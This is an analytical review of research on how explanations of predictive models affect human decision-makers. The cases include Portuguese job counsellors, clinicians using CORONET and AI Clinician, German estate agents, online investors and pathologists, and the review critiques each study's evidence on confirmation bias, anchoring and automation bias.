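Nobody asked the counsellors which features they considered important. Wan and colleagues inferred it from the ratings, using a regression that predicts the final rating from the candidate's features. The method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. By raising the penalty, the researchers cut the list to seven features:

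- age
- being between 36 and 45
- being over 56
- receiving a social integration subsidy
- having left the last job because the contract ended
- earlier suspensions of a subsidy
- an earlier spell of long-term unemployment

They treat these as the "strong causes" in the counsellors' shared mental model. The overlap for a candidate is the number of strong causes among the six features in the explanation. Suppose a man of 58 receives the subsidy and has been long-term unemployed before. The model rates his risk as high, and the explanation lists his age, his being over 56, the subsidy, his earlier long-term unemployment and two features that are not strong causes. The overlap is four, although his age and his being over 56 are the same fact about him.

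The software can calculate SHAP values without displaying them, so every candidate in the control group also has an overlap, which the comparison depends on.

### Two differences and a third

Counsellors may find a 58-year-old on a subsidy easier or harder to judge than a candidate with none of the seven features, so comparing their confidence in the two cases would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the case. A difference-in-differences analysis removes the effect of the case by using the control group, which saw the same kinds of candidate without explanations. The coefficients in the paper's appendix give the following average confidence levels.

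| | No overlapping features | Four or more overlapping features |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown | 3.628 | 3.768 |
| No explanation | 3.878 | 3.734 |
| Difference | −0.250 | +0.034 |

The two differences differ by 0.034 − (−0.250) = 0.284. This figure fell to 0.078 when Wan and colleagues compared four or more overlapping features with at most one, and to 0.028 when they compared four or more with at most two.

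They conclude that counsellors become relatively more confident when an explanation confirms their beliefs, but in absolute terms, an explanation with four or more familiar reasons raised confidence by only 0.034 on a five-point scale. Most of the 0.284-point difference arises because counsellors who saw six unfamiliar reasons were a quarter of a point less confident than counsellors who saw none. Cases with six unfamiliar reasons were also rare. Judging by the published standard errors, they made up only about one in 25 of the cases with at most two overlapping features.

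A second analysis covered the features associated with counsellors changing the model's rating. The relative gain in confidence with two or more of these features in the explanation, compared with none, was 0.265 when counsellors raised the rating and 0.099 when they lowered it.

### Six centres and thousands of ratings

Wan and colleagues used a randomisation test to check whether these differences could be due to chance. The test draws observations at random many times and records the difference each time. In the comparison with no overlap, only 5% of the random differences exceeded 0.066, so the observed difference of 0.284 looks very unlikely to be due to chance.

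The researchers assigned whole job centres to see explanations or not, because the technology didn't allow them to assign individual counsellors. The test, however, assumes that each candidate was separately assigned at random. Ratings from one centre share its counsellors, managers and local labour market, so thousands of them carry much less independent information than the test assumes. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a one-sided test based on the actual assignment could not produce a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if the real assignment gave the largest effect of all 20.

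The smallest result, 0.028, is weak even by the paper's own test. It just exceeds the 5% threshold of 0.027, and the corresponding regression isn't significant at that level.

A difference-in-differences removes any constant gap between centres, such as a habit of giving higher confidence scores, but not a gap that exists only for some kinds of candidate. Wan and colleagues consider such a gap unlikely because the effect is larger when the contrast in overlap is larger, and differences between centres would have to mimic that pattern. But the three comparisons are not independent. The group with at most one overlapping feature includes all the cases with none, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that those cases account for nearly all of the group's fall in confidence. One unusual set of candidates, diluted in progressively larger groups, could produce most of the decline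 in the effect from 0.284 to 0.028. A separate regression on the number of overlapping features better supports a gradual effect, of 0.025 points per feature.

The two groups of counsellors did not differ significantly in age, education, length of service or gender, but they did in how many candidates they saw per month (p = 0.04), which could affect how sure a counsellor feels.

### Whose beliefs were they?

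The seven strong causes come from ratings that counsellors gave after seeing the model's rating. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the regression describes the judgement of "algorithm + human", but they assume that this is close to the human's judgement alone because the counsellor is responsible for the rating.

Their own results cast doubt on this. Final ratings were higher for candidates who received the social integration subsidy, and the subsidy has the largest weight of the seven. Yet it is also on the list of features that led counsellors to lower the model's rating. The same is true of an earlier spell of long-term unemployment. The simplest explanation is that the model gave these features a lot of weight and the counsellors, who would have given them less, mostly let its rating stand. (Part of the pattern is mechanical, since a counsellor can keep or lower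 a high rating but can't raise it.)

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, a later paper by the same team (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), gives further reason for doubt. It summarises the model's predictions with nine features, which include five of the seven supposed beliefs. So, to some extent, a high overlap may only mean that the explanation listed the model's usual reasons. The fall in confidence when there was no overlap would then show that unusual explanations unsettle counsellors, which is reasonable and need not involve confirmation bias.

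The count also leaves out whether a factor raises or lowers risk. If counsellors think a degree protects people from long unemployment and the explanation lists a degree as a reason for high risk, the two contradict each other, but the overlap still increases by one because both include "education".

### Confidence without accuracy

The 2022 paper calls the extra confidence unwarranted, but it measures only confidence. Judging whether confidence is warranted requires knowing how often the ratings were right. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the same intervention, found that explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions.

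The 2024 paper examines accuracy more closely, using data from December 2021 on the candidates' outcomes. This time Wan and colleagues inferred beliefs from the control group alone, whose counsellors had seen no explanations. They looked for a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed, and found that college education was one. The model associated it with higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

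The analysis covers 5,728 candidates the model rated high risk. Counsellors who saw explanations were less accurate than those who did not, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the leading features and by 13.9 points when it was. Most of the additional loss of accuracy came from ratings that the counsellors had changed.

When the explanation included college education, counsellors who kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident than their counterparts in the control group, and those who lowered it were about 0.06 points less confident. The overlap mechanism doesn't predict the higher confidence among those who kept the rating, because college education as a reason contradicted the counsellors' apparent belief. However, the explanation may have influenced which counsellors kept the rating.

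These results come from the same six centres, so the doubts about chance apply here too. Many of the candidates were also looking for work during the pandemic, and a counsellor who lowers a high rating is right only if the candidate avoids a year of unemployment. The pandemic would therefore have made whichever group was more inclined to lower the ratings of people who then struggled to find work look less accurate.

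A belief that conflicts with the model is not necessarily mistaken. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, conclude from data in Flanders that counsellors appear to have valuable private information about job seekers. Results from the control group in the 2024 paper also hint that counsellors' views of graduates had some value. Changing a high rating was associated with a loss of 43 points in accuracy in most cases, but only 16 points where college education was a leading feature. Even in those cases, counsellors would have done better on average to leave the rating alone.

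A laboratory study separates confidence from accuracy more clearly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and asked for an answer three times, first unaided, then after a system's prediction, and finally after an explanation of that prediction.

| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
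| Unaided | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved the answers and left confidence about the same, while the explanation raised confidence without improving the answers. In another study by the same researchers, however, a language model's explanations considerably raised accuracy on logic questions. A rise in confidence is therefore not evidence of better or worse judgement.

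### What a matching reason adds

The counsellor in the invented example knows that the man is 58 before she opens the software. When the explanation lists his age, she learns that the model used it. Because the model learned from past cases, this could give some support to her view that age matters in general. But she needs that support only once. By the hundredth candidate, a line about age adds nothing to what she knows about age or the person in front of her, though it may still feel like agreement from a second expert.

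Research on advice from other people suggests that this feeling is common. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people gained confidence from opinions that agreed only because they were redundant. In the agency, the redundancy is clear, since the counsellor and the model use the same registration data.

She may also misread the line. Wan and colleagues point out that a reader can easily take it to mean that being over 56 causes long unemployment, rather than just a high score. A reader who already believes this is probably the least likely to notice the mistake.

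The overlap therefore measures familiarity rather than a connection to the case. For this man, that connection could be the share of similar candidates who found work within a year, or the fact that the model's data leave out a job offer he mentioned at the desk. Either could change the counsellor's rating, even if it matches the model's.

The team's 2022 paper suggests regularly showing counsellors candidates' features alongside their outcomes. The 2024 paper adds that counsellors should learn why the model associates a degree with higher risk, and where they and the model have each been wrong. Counsellors received no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment, so those with misplaced confidence had no way of finding out.

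### Faster when they agreed

If a matching explanation reassures people, they should also stop thinking sooner. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports decision times consistent with this. The researchers asked 23 healthcare professionals, mostly doctors, to decide whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET scored each patient from 0 to 3 and recommended admission for scores above 1.

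Participants saw the score and the recommendation for all ten patients, and for the last five they also saw a two-part explanation. A scatter plot showed where the patient fell among all the patients in the training data, with their scores and actual outcomes, and a bar chart showed the SHAP contributions of the patient's features.

| Median time per decision | Same as the recommendation | Against the recommendation |
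|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

With the explanation, counsellors decided significantly faster when they followed the recommendation than when they went against it. They also followed it faster than they did with the score alone (p = 0.04). The increase from 61 to 84 seconds was not significant. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in the quick agreement and possible protection against automation bias in the longer reflection.

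However, everyone saw the patients in the same order, and the explained cases always came last. Wysocki and colleagues mention that participants may have lost interest or become used to the layout, and that their questionnaire could not rule this out. Nine of the 23 finished it in less than 15 minutes, although the researchers had expected it to take about 30. Practice and boredom should speed up all decisions, so they don't easily account for slower disagreement, but the choice of patients could have contributed to it. One explained case, Christine, came with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and 12 participants overrode it. If her case took longer to work through, that alone would have raised the median time for disagreement.

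It's also unclear what "agreement" means, because the researchers compared the recommendation with the final decision and did not record what participants thought beforehand. Someone who accepted the advice without thinking counts as agreeing, as does someone who changed her mind to follow it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who spent longer on a case had more opportunity to find a reason to disagree.

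Röthlingshöfer and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a diagnosis before giving advice. Their 81 lay participants read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard scripted advice, with a brief explanation, that either confirmed or contradicted their choice. Confidence rose after confirmation but barely changed after contradiction, when decisions also took longer. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the contradicted trials and 1.2% of the confirmed ones. So the pattern in the clinicians' times also appears when the experimenter controls whether the advice agrees. But all the advice came with an explanation, so this study can't show whether the explanation contributed. It also can't show how much of the added confidence was mistaken, because no diagnosis counted as correct.

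Wysocki and colleagues did have correct answers, and CORONET's recommendation was misleading in two of their cases. CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19, so it recommended discharging Daniel, who had a dangerous reaction to chemotherapy, and Christine, who also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. Of the 23 participants, 15 discharged Daniel, whose case came with the score only, and 11 discharged Christine, whose case came with the explanation. Because there was only one case of each kind and the patients differed, this is weak evidence about whether the explanation helped. The bar chart included only features that the model used, so it could not have shown what was missing. A sentence stating that the score ignores complications of cancer treatment would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to discharge Christine.

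## Estate agents and the beliefs they took from a pricing model

Wan and colleagues had to infer the employment counsellors' beliefs from their ratings, and they studied confidence rather than whether the explanations changed those beliefs. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured how people weighed information before, during and after using a system. They ran one experiment with members of the public and another with real-estate professionals. In both, feature lists changed how people later judged cases without the system, and a list influenced people more when it agreed with what they already thought.

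### Investing in strangers

In the first experiment, 607 people from the online research platform Prolific played an investment game. In each round, the investor has 10 units of money and sees ten traits of a borrower, including agreeableness, patience, competitiveness and whether the person has older siblings. She can keep the money or invest all of it. If she invests, she ends the round with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing if he doesn't. An investor who cares only about her average earnings should invest whenever she thinks repayment is more likely than not. The borrowers were 50 people from an earlier study at a German university, who had already decided whether they would repay.

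Everyone first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 more with a model that predicted whether each borrower would repay, and finally reconsidered the first ten borrowers without the model. In the middle stage, 306 people saw only the prediction and 301 also saw an explanation. The explanation came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that generates many slight variations of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each trait had a coloured bar, green if it counted towards repayment and red if it counted against, and a longer bar meant a stronger influence.

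In an online appendix, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz report that participants earned $5.52 on average for about 27 minutes, including a fixed fee of $4. The participants were not shown any results until the end, so they could not tell from experience whether the model was any good.

The researchers estimated each trait's weight from the decisions. If investors fund patient borrowers much more often than otherwise similar impatient ones, patience has a large positive weight. The effect of the explanations is again a difference-in-differences. It is the change in a weight since the first stage among people who saw explanations, minus the same change among people who saw only predictions. Bauer and colleagues did not interpret the results for four of the ten traits, because the two groups may have weighed them differently from the start.

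While people could see the explanations, they gave 240% more weight to competitiveness and 95% more to patience, the traits that influenced the model most. They gave 45% less weight to agreeableness, which investors had initially considered by far the most important trait but the model hardly used. They also gave 27% less weight to the prediction itself.

In the last stage, without the system, people still gave competitiveness 149% more weight and patience 59% more, but agreeableness had returned to roughly its old weight. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on any trait. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people kept the lessons that fitted their beliefs, since they had already counted competitiveness against borrowers and patience in their favour.

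The game alone can't establish this. The lesson about agreeableness was that it doesn't matter, and a very short bar may be easier to forget than a long red one. Bauer and colleagues also gave the explanation group instructions for reading the bars, with an example in which high competitiveness was relatively strong evidence against repayment. The other group did not see this example, so some of the added weight on competitiveness may come from the instructions.

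### When caution did not pay

The explanations also made decisions worse.

| Correct decisions | Alone, before | With the system | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the loss involved the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, investors with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without. Nearly all these refusals must have been mistakes, because the published accuracy figures imply that almost every such borrower repaid. The investors with explanations had acted on the red bar for competitiveness and disregarded the prediction, which already accounted for competitiveness and the other nine traits.

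However, nearly 80% of all the borrowers repaid, so someone who invested every time would have been right more often than the model, which was right about 69% of the time. In such a game, anything that makes investors more reluctant is likely to reduce their accuracy. The same reluctance could have helped if most borrowers had kept the money.

### Beliefs in euros per square metre

For the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues contacted about 6,000 professionals through a German real-estate association, and 153 took part. The participants, who included estate agents, valuers and property developers, had worked in the industry for 13.8 years on average. They estimated the listing price per square metre of real apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. They earned a point for each estimate within 500 euros of the actual figure, and the ten highest scorers received 100 euros each.

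The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green Party voters was below, around or above the city average. In the first stage, each expert valued four apartments using one slider for each attribute. The price started at an average of 9,600 euros, and each slider could add or subtract up to 2,500. The slider settings recorded the experts' beliefs directly, and the experts rated their confidence in those beliefs from 1 to 5.

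In the second stage, the experts estimated the total price of eight other apartments. One group worked alone, another saw a model's predicted price, and a third also saw the SHAP value, in euros, of each of the three attributes. All the experts then returned to the first four apartments and set the sliders again without help.

Between the two rounds, the average slider setting moved by 166 euros in the group that worked alone, 165 in the group that saw predictions and 299 in the group that saw explanations. Because even the experts who worked alone were fairly inconsistent, only about 133 of the 299 euros can be attributed to the explanations.

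To find out whether beliefs moved towards the explanation, Bauer and colleagues treated each later belief as a mixture:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Here 1 − a is the weight of advice, with the explanation as the advice. The regression that estimates the weights does not force them to add up to 1. In that regression, explanations raised the weight on the SHAP values by about 0.25 and reduced the weight on the expert's own earlier belief by about as much.

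They then checked whether the weight depended on agreement. They counted an explanation as agreeing with the earlier belief if both raised the price or both lowered it, which happened about half the time.

| Confidence in the earlier belief | Weight on an explanation that disagreed | Weight on an explanation that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low (1 to 3) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High (4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

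The difference between agreement and disagreement was significant overall and for confident beliefs, but not for less confident ones. Confident experts gave agreeing explanations no more weight than unsure experts did, but they gave less weight to explanations that contradicted them.

Agreement by sign is a crude measure, since an expert who values a balcony at 50 euros counts as confirmed by a SHAP value of 600. Bauer and colleagues report that their main findings held under a stricter definition based on the distance between the two values. A more serious limit is that the 708 beliefs in this analysis came from only 59 experts, who gave 12 each, and only 222 of those beliefs were confident. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the contrast between confident and unsure experts could be due to chance.

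### How a wrong belief survives

Take a flat in Frankfurt with a balcony, in a district with many Green voters. An invented estate agent is confident that such a district lowers the price by 400 euros per square metre. The model associates it with a higher price, and the explanations in the experiment put the average effect at +652 euros. With the estimated weights for a confident belief that the explanation contradicts, her later belief would be:

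0.496 × (−400) + 0.145 × 652 ≈ −104 euros

This calculation is only an illustration, because it leaves out the regression's adjustments for the individual expert and the apartment. She now subtracts less for the district, but she still thinks it makes the apartment cheaper. If she had given the contradicting explanation the same weight as an agreeing one (0.446), her estimate of the district's effect would have been about +92 euros, and she would have thought the district made the apartment more expensive.

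Her belief moved by 296 euros, but the explanation's term in the equation accounts for only 95 of them. The rest comes from the lower weight given to her earlier answer. Some of that would have happened anyway, since the experts who worked alone also gave second answers that differed from their first.

She can even accept the model's price without giving up her belief. If the model values the flat at more than she expected, she can attribute the difference to Frankfurt or the balcony. Her estimate would improve, but her reasons for it would still be wrong. The line "+652" does little to prevent this, because it doesn't explain why Green voters and high prices go together.

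### Bias or reasonable doubt

Bauer and colleagues call the asymmetry confirmation bias because, they argue, a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched her beliefs. That is true if she already knows how reliable the model is, but otherwise a mismatch is also evidence about the model's reliability.

Suppose the agent thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound model gets the direction of an effect right 90% of the time, and a worthless one 50% of the time. She is 90% sure that Green voters lower prices. The probability that a sound model agrees with her is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a worthless one. If the model agrees, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or 62%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or 26%.

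| How sure she is | Probability that the model is sound if it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 26% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% |

So a person without any bias would also give less weight to an explanation that contradicted her, and the asymmetry would be much smaller if she was unsure. The experts' answers show the same pattern. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, found that people's trust in the accuracy of the predictions influenced how much they changed their beliefs, which also fits this account. The published results don't show whether the experts' confident beliefs were more accurate than the others, which would determine whether their doubt was justified.

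People can also keep a belief after seeing an explanation but become less sure of it. In *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations reduced confidence only when they revealed that the system's logic differed from the user's. This could correct overconfidence, but it could also make people who were doing well doubt themselves. The counsellors who saw six unfamiliar reasons were also less confident.

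### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

At the end of the second experiment, each expert priced one more apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and the model's training data included no apartments from there. The average estimates, in euros per square metre, were as follows.

| Group | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
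|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 4,752 | 5,231 | +479 |
| Saw predictions | 5,141 | 4,600 | −541 |
| Saw predictions and explanations | 3,140 | 6,092 | +2,952 |

The explanations had associated a high share of Green voters with higher prices in Frankfurt and Cologne, and a low share with lower prices. Experts who had seen the explanations followed the same pattern when they priced the Chemnitz apartments. Compared with the other two groups, they gave significantly lower estimates where there were few Green voters (p < 0.05), but the evidence that they gave higher estimates where there were many is weaker (p < 0.1). The effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most.

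The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size. In the explanations, districts with many and few Green voters differed by 1,265 euros (652 versus −613). The experts' estimates for Chemnitz differed by more than twice as much, although apartments there cost far less. Each average is probably based on only about 20 people, since each expert priced one apartment and there were three levels of Green support. The two groups without explanations also differ by 1,020 euros in the last column, which gives some idea of how much could be noise.

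Bauer and colleagues consider it overgeneralisation to carry the belief over to Chemnitz, because the main predictors of price there are considerably different. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so there is no evidence that the belief made the estimates worse.

They also warn of an effect on organisations that they did not test. If each reviewer mainly learns what fits her existing beliefs, her decisions may become more consistent but differ more from her colleagues' decisions. A recruiter who already thinks women are less productive could take a negative value for "female" as confirmation and apply it to other jobs, while her colleagues ignore it.

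### When a changed belief is an improvement

The pricing model explained 72% of the variation in listing prices on data it had not seen, so an expert who shifted their weights towards its figures may have learned something true about Frankfurt. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the experts' beliefs with price differences between otherwise similar apartments. The SHAP values can't serve as the standard because they describe how the model uses an attribute. For instance, if Green voters tend to live near the city centre, part of the 652 euros could be due to the central location.

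Bauer and colleagues suggest that managers discuss conflicting explanations openly with employees and present the arguments for those explanations. They also suggest testing explanations of the model's overall behaviour, which might make it harder for people to pick the individual cases that suit them.

Both experiments used feature lists, so they don't show whether people would learn less selectively from an explanation tied to the case. For the confident agent, such an explanation could compare two similar Frankfurt flats, one in a district with many Green voters and one in a district with few, and give both listing prices. She could then check whether the more expensive flat was also closer to the centre. If it was, her doubts about the Green voters might be partly right.

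## Anchoring on first impressions, drug doses and tumour estimates

The estate agents' experiment showed that an explanation can change the beliefs behind an estimate, but it is less clear whether one can weaken the influence of a number the reviewer has already seen. The two main theories of anchoring suggest opposite answers. In the older theory, people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too early. An explanation might give them reasons to keep adjusting. In the other theory, selective accessibility, people consider whether the anchor could be the answer, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts still influence them even if they reject the anchor. A feature list could make this worse. When the doctor on the ward sees 43% followed by "earlier admissions" and "creatinine", she gets two facts that fit the number before she has thought of any herself.

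To test whether an explanation weakens an anchor, an experimenter has to vary both the explanation and the anchor. In an invented example, half of a group of doctors see a score of 43% for a patient and the other half see 23%. Without an explanation, their average final estimates are 36% and 26%, so the 20-point difference in scores produces a 10-point difference in estimates. With an explanation, the averages are 32% and 28%, a difference of 4 points. An experiment that varied only the score could measure the anchor's effect but couldn't show whether the explanation weakens it. If only the explanation varied, the estimates may change for reasons unrelated to anchoring.

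### Asking prices for used cars

In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) ran two online experiments in which 390 people in total estimated the fair market price of six used cars from a German website. Half of the cars came with an anchor, such as a high asking price or an advertisement for a different kind of product. Some participants saw a list of feature attributions, others saw a model's evaluation of whether the asking price was fair, and others saw both.

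The feature attributions alone improved the estimates when there was no asking price, so people could use them. But they did not reduce the effect of either anchor. The evaluation of the asking price helped people estimate fair prices despite the anchors, with or without feature attributions.

This is the most direct evidence on whether explanations weaken anchors, but the doctor's situation is different because the model's own score is the anchor on the ward. Here the anchor came from the seller, and the model offered a way to correct it. The evaluation also had an advantage because it was about the anchor itself. Someone who learns that an asking price is too high knows which way to adjust, while someone given a list of the car's characteristics has to work that out. Some influence from the asking price may also be reasonable, since sellers know something about their cars. The advertisement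 carries no such information, so it is a cleaner test of bias.

### Kitchen rules and first impressions

An early impression of a system can also act as an anchor, but Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists couldn't separate this effect from the effect of the suggestions themselves. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of early experience in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* by changing the order in which people saw a system's strengths and weaknesses.

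Their participants were university students who had to decide whether a kitchen's staff were following its rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. For evidence, they searched 30 cooking videos by choosing an action, an object and a location, and a model sorted the videos into those that matched and those that didn't. The model recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.

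Four of the rules involved things the model was good at recognising, and four involved things it was bad at recognising. One group began with the first set and the other group with the second. A ninth rule, always in the middle, was an attention check, and Nourani and colleagues excluded six people who failed it. The remaining 110 participants had all judged the same rules by the end.

Of these, 54 also saw explanations. For each video, the software marked the segments the model had relied on, listed the three combinations of action, object and location the model rated most likely, and showed its confidence in each component. The explanation was more than a feature list because participants could play a marked segment and check whether it contained a pineapple. The other 56 could also play the videos, but without the marks.

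| Outcome | Weaknesses first, compared with strengths first | Explanations, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Rules judged wrongly | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Estimated accuracy on things the model recognised well | Lower, and too low | No significant difference |
| Correct predictions of the model's output | No significant difference | No significant difference (59.9% and 60.1%) |
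| Confidence in those predictions | Lower among people without explanations | Higher |
| Searches per rule | No significant difference | Fewer |

Judging by the published test statistic, the difference in errors between the two orders was about half a standard deviation. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, with participants who saw the tool do well at first trusting it too much. If so, their extra errors should be mostly in the rules the model handled badly, but the published comparison covers all the rules together. Alternatively, participants who started with the difficult rules may have got into the habit of watching the videos themselves. In a study by Kim and colleagues that the paper cites, early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors did so only temporarily.

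Participants who saw the model's weaknesses first made fewer errors, but they underestimated what it could do, which could lead them to waste time checking results that were almost certainly right.

The explanations did not significantly change the number of errors or the effect of order on errors. When participants predicted whether the model would match each of 12 images to a search, they got about seven right with or without explanations, but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their answers. The increase was clear among people who had seen the model's weaknesses first. The explanations seem to have reduced their early doubts about the model without helping them predict it better.

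The lack of an effect on errors is weak evidence because each combination of order and explanation had fewer than 30 participants. If order made a difference of half a standard deviation without explanations and none with them, I roughly calculate that a study of this size would detect that change only about one time in four. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that first impressions matter, but it can't rule out that explanations weaken their effect.

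### Drug doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), the possible anchor was a dose. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors, with a median of 11 years of clinical experience, prescribed for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose how much intravenous fluid to give over the next hour and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

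Each doctor completed 16 trials, of which the first four were practice. Each of the other 12 showed one of four screens. The first showed only the patient's data. The second added a chart of the doses that other doctors had prescribed for similar patients. The third added the doses suggested by AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients, and the fourth showed those suggestions with a list of five features. Every doctor used all four screens, but for different patients. The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

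| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| System's suggestion | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| System's suggestion and feature list | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The suggestion changed the doses, and adding the feature list made no noticeable difference. However, the p-values are for comparisons between each screen and the patient's data alone, not between the feature list and the suggestion without it. If the published standard deviations describe variation across the study's 24 patients, the list could still have raised or lowered the average shift in fluid by around 40 ml per hour.

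The shifts are also absolute, so 50 ml more and 50 ml less both count as 50. They therefore don't show how far the doctors moved towards the suggestion, and they include chance differences between the doctors who saw each screen. Chance could account for a good part of the 90 ml shift, since the shift for other doctors' doses was 70 ml and not significant.

When the recommendation was below the average dose without advice, the doctors' doses became more alike, as they would if every doctor had moved the same fraction of the way towards it. When the recommendation was above that average, the doses varied more, which suggests that some doctors followed it and others resisted it. The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the system or from other doctors' prescriptions.

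The study can't show whether the doctors moved too far. Experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues had no correct answer to compare with. The comparison with other doctors' doses also doesn't show that people trust machines more than colleagues, because the system suggested different doses from the ones other doctors had prescribed and gave a single figure instead of a distribution.

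The feature list was a particularly limited explanation. AI Clinician assigns each patient to one of 750 groups and suggests a dose for the group. The list contained the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so it showed why the patient belonged to the group but gave no reason for the dose. A doctor could learn very little from it about whether, for example, 90 ml more fluid was a good idea. Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

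Nagendran and colleagues give other possible reasons why the list had no visible effect. The suggestion may already have persuaded everyone who was open to it, or the doctors may have decided early on whether to read the list and then stuck to that habit. They also cite an experiment outside medicine by Shafti and colleagues, in which both good and bad explanations increased the influence of advice. Simply having an explanation may have reassured people in that experiment.

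Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5, averaging 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained suggestions, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that it is doubtful whether such ratings are a good way to evaluate explanations. Strictly, an explanation's effect on a doctor is the difference it makes to how closely she follows suggestions. The study could hardly measure this for individual doctors because it had only a few trials on each screen.

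### Tumour cells, estimated twice

Rosbach and colleagues had the same experts judge the same images without and with a model, so they could calculate reliance on the model for each judgement. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each tissue image. Pathologists do this routinely because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

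The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples. They made tumour estimates for 20 images unaided, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the model's predictions. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

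Every prediction came with explanations. The screen showed prototypes, which are examples meant to illustrate the model's reasoning, and marked the cells the model had detected. An expert could use these image-specific marks to check whether a cell counted as a tumour cell really was one. But nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the study can't separate the influence of the explanations from that of the predictions. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the prototypes increased trust and therefore reliance.

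| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error, with the model | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong predictions | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 38 cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Average reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The researchers measured automation bias by counting the cases in which an expert was on the correct side of the 25% threshold when unaided but moved to the wrong side when aided by a model that was also wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. The rate would be higher if it covered only the cases in which the expert had been right and the model wrong, which are the only ones where this error could occur.

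In another 29 cases, a correct prediction moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. Estimates were closer to the truth on average with the model, but when experts crossed the threshold to agree with it, they ended up on the wrong side more often than the right one. Someone deciding whether to send a sample for sequencing might care more about these crossings than about average accuracy.

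### How strong was the pull?

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the experts gave to their own unaided estimates and to the model's. In a regression on all the aided estimates, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44 respectively, which they interpret as moderate anchoring. But the model was closer to the truth than the unaided expert in 297 cases and further away in 234, so by this count it was slightly more accurate. A weight of around half would then be sensible under the benchmark for combining independent estimates, and 0.44 is not evidence of bias.

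The experts gave the model's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that people discounted poor advice but could not ignore it. That would be a drawback, but experts who don't know which predictions are poor can't be expected to ignore them.

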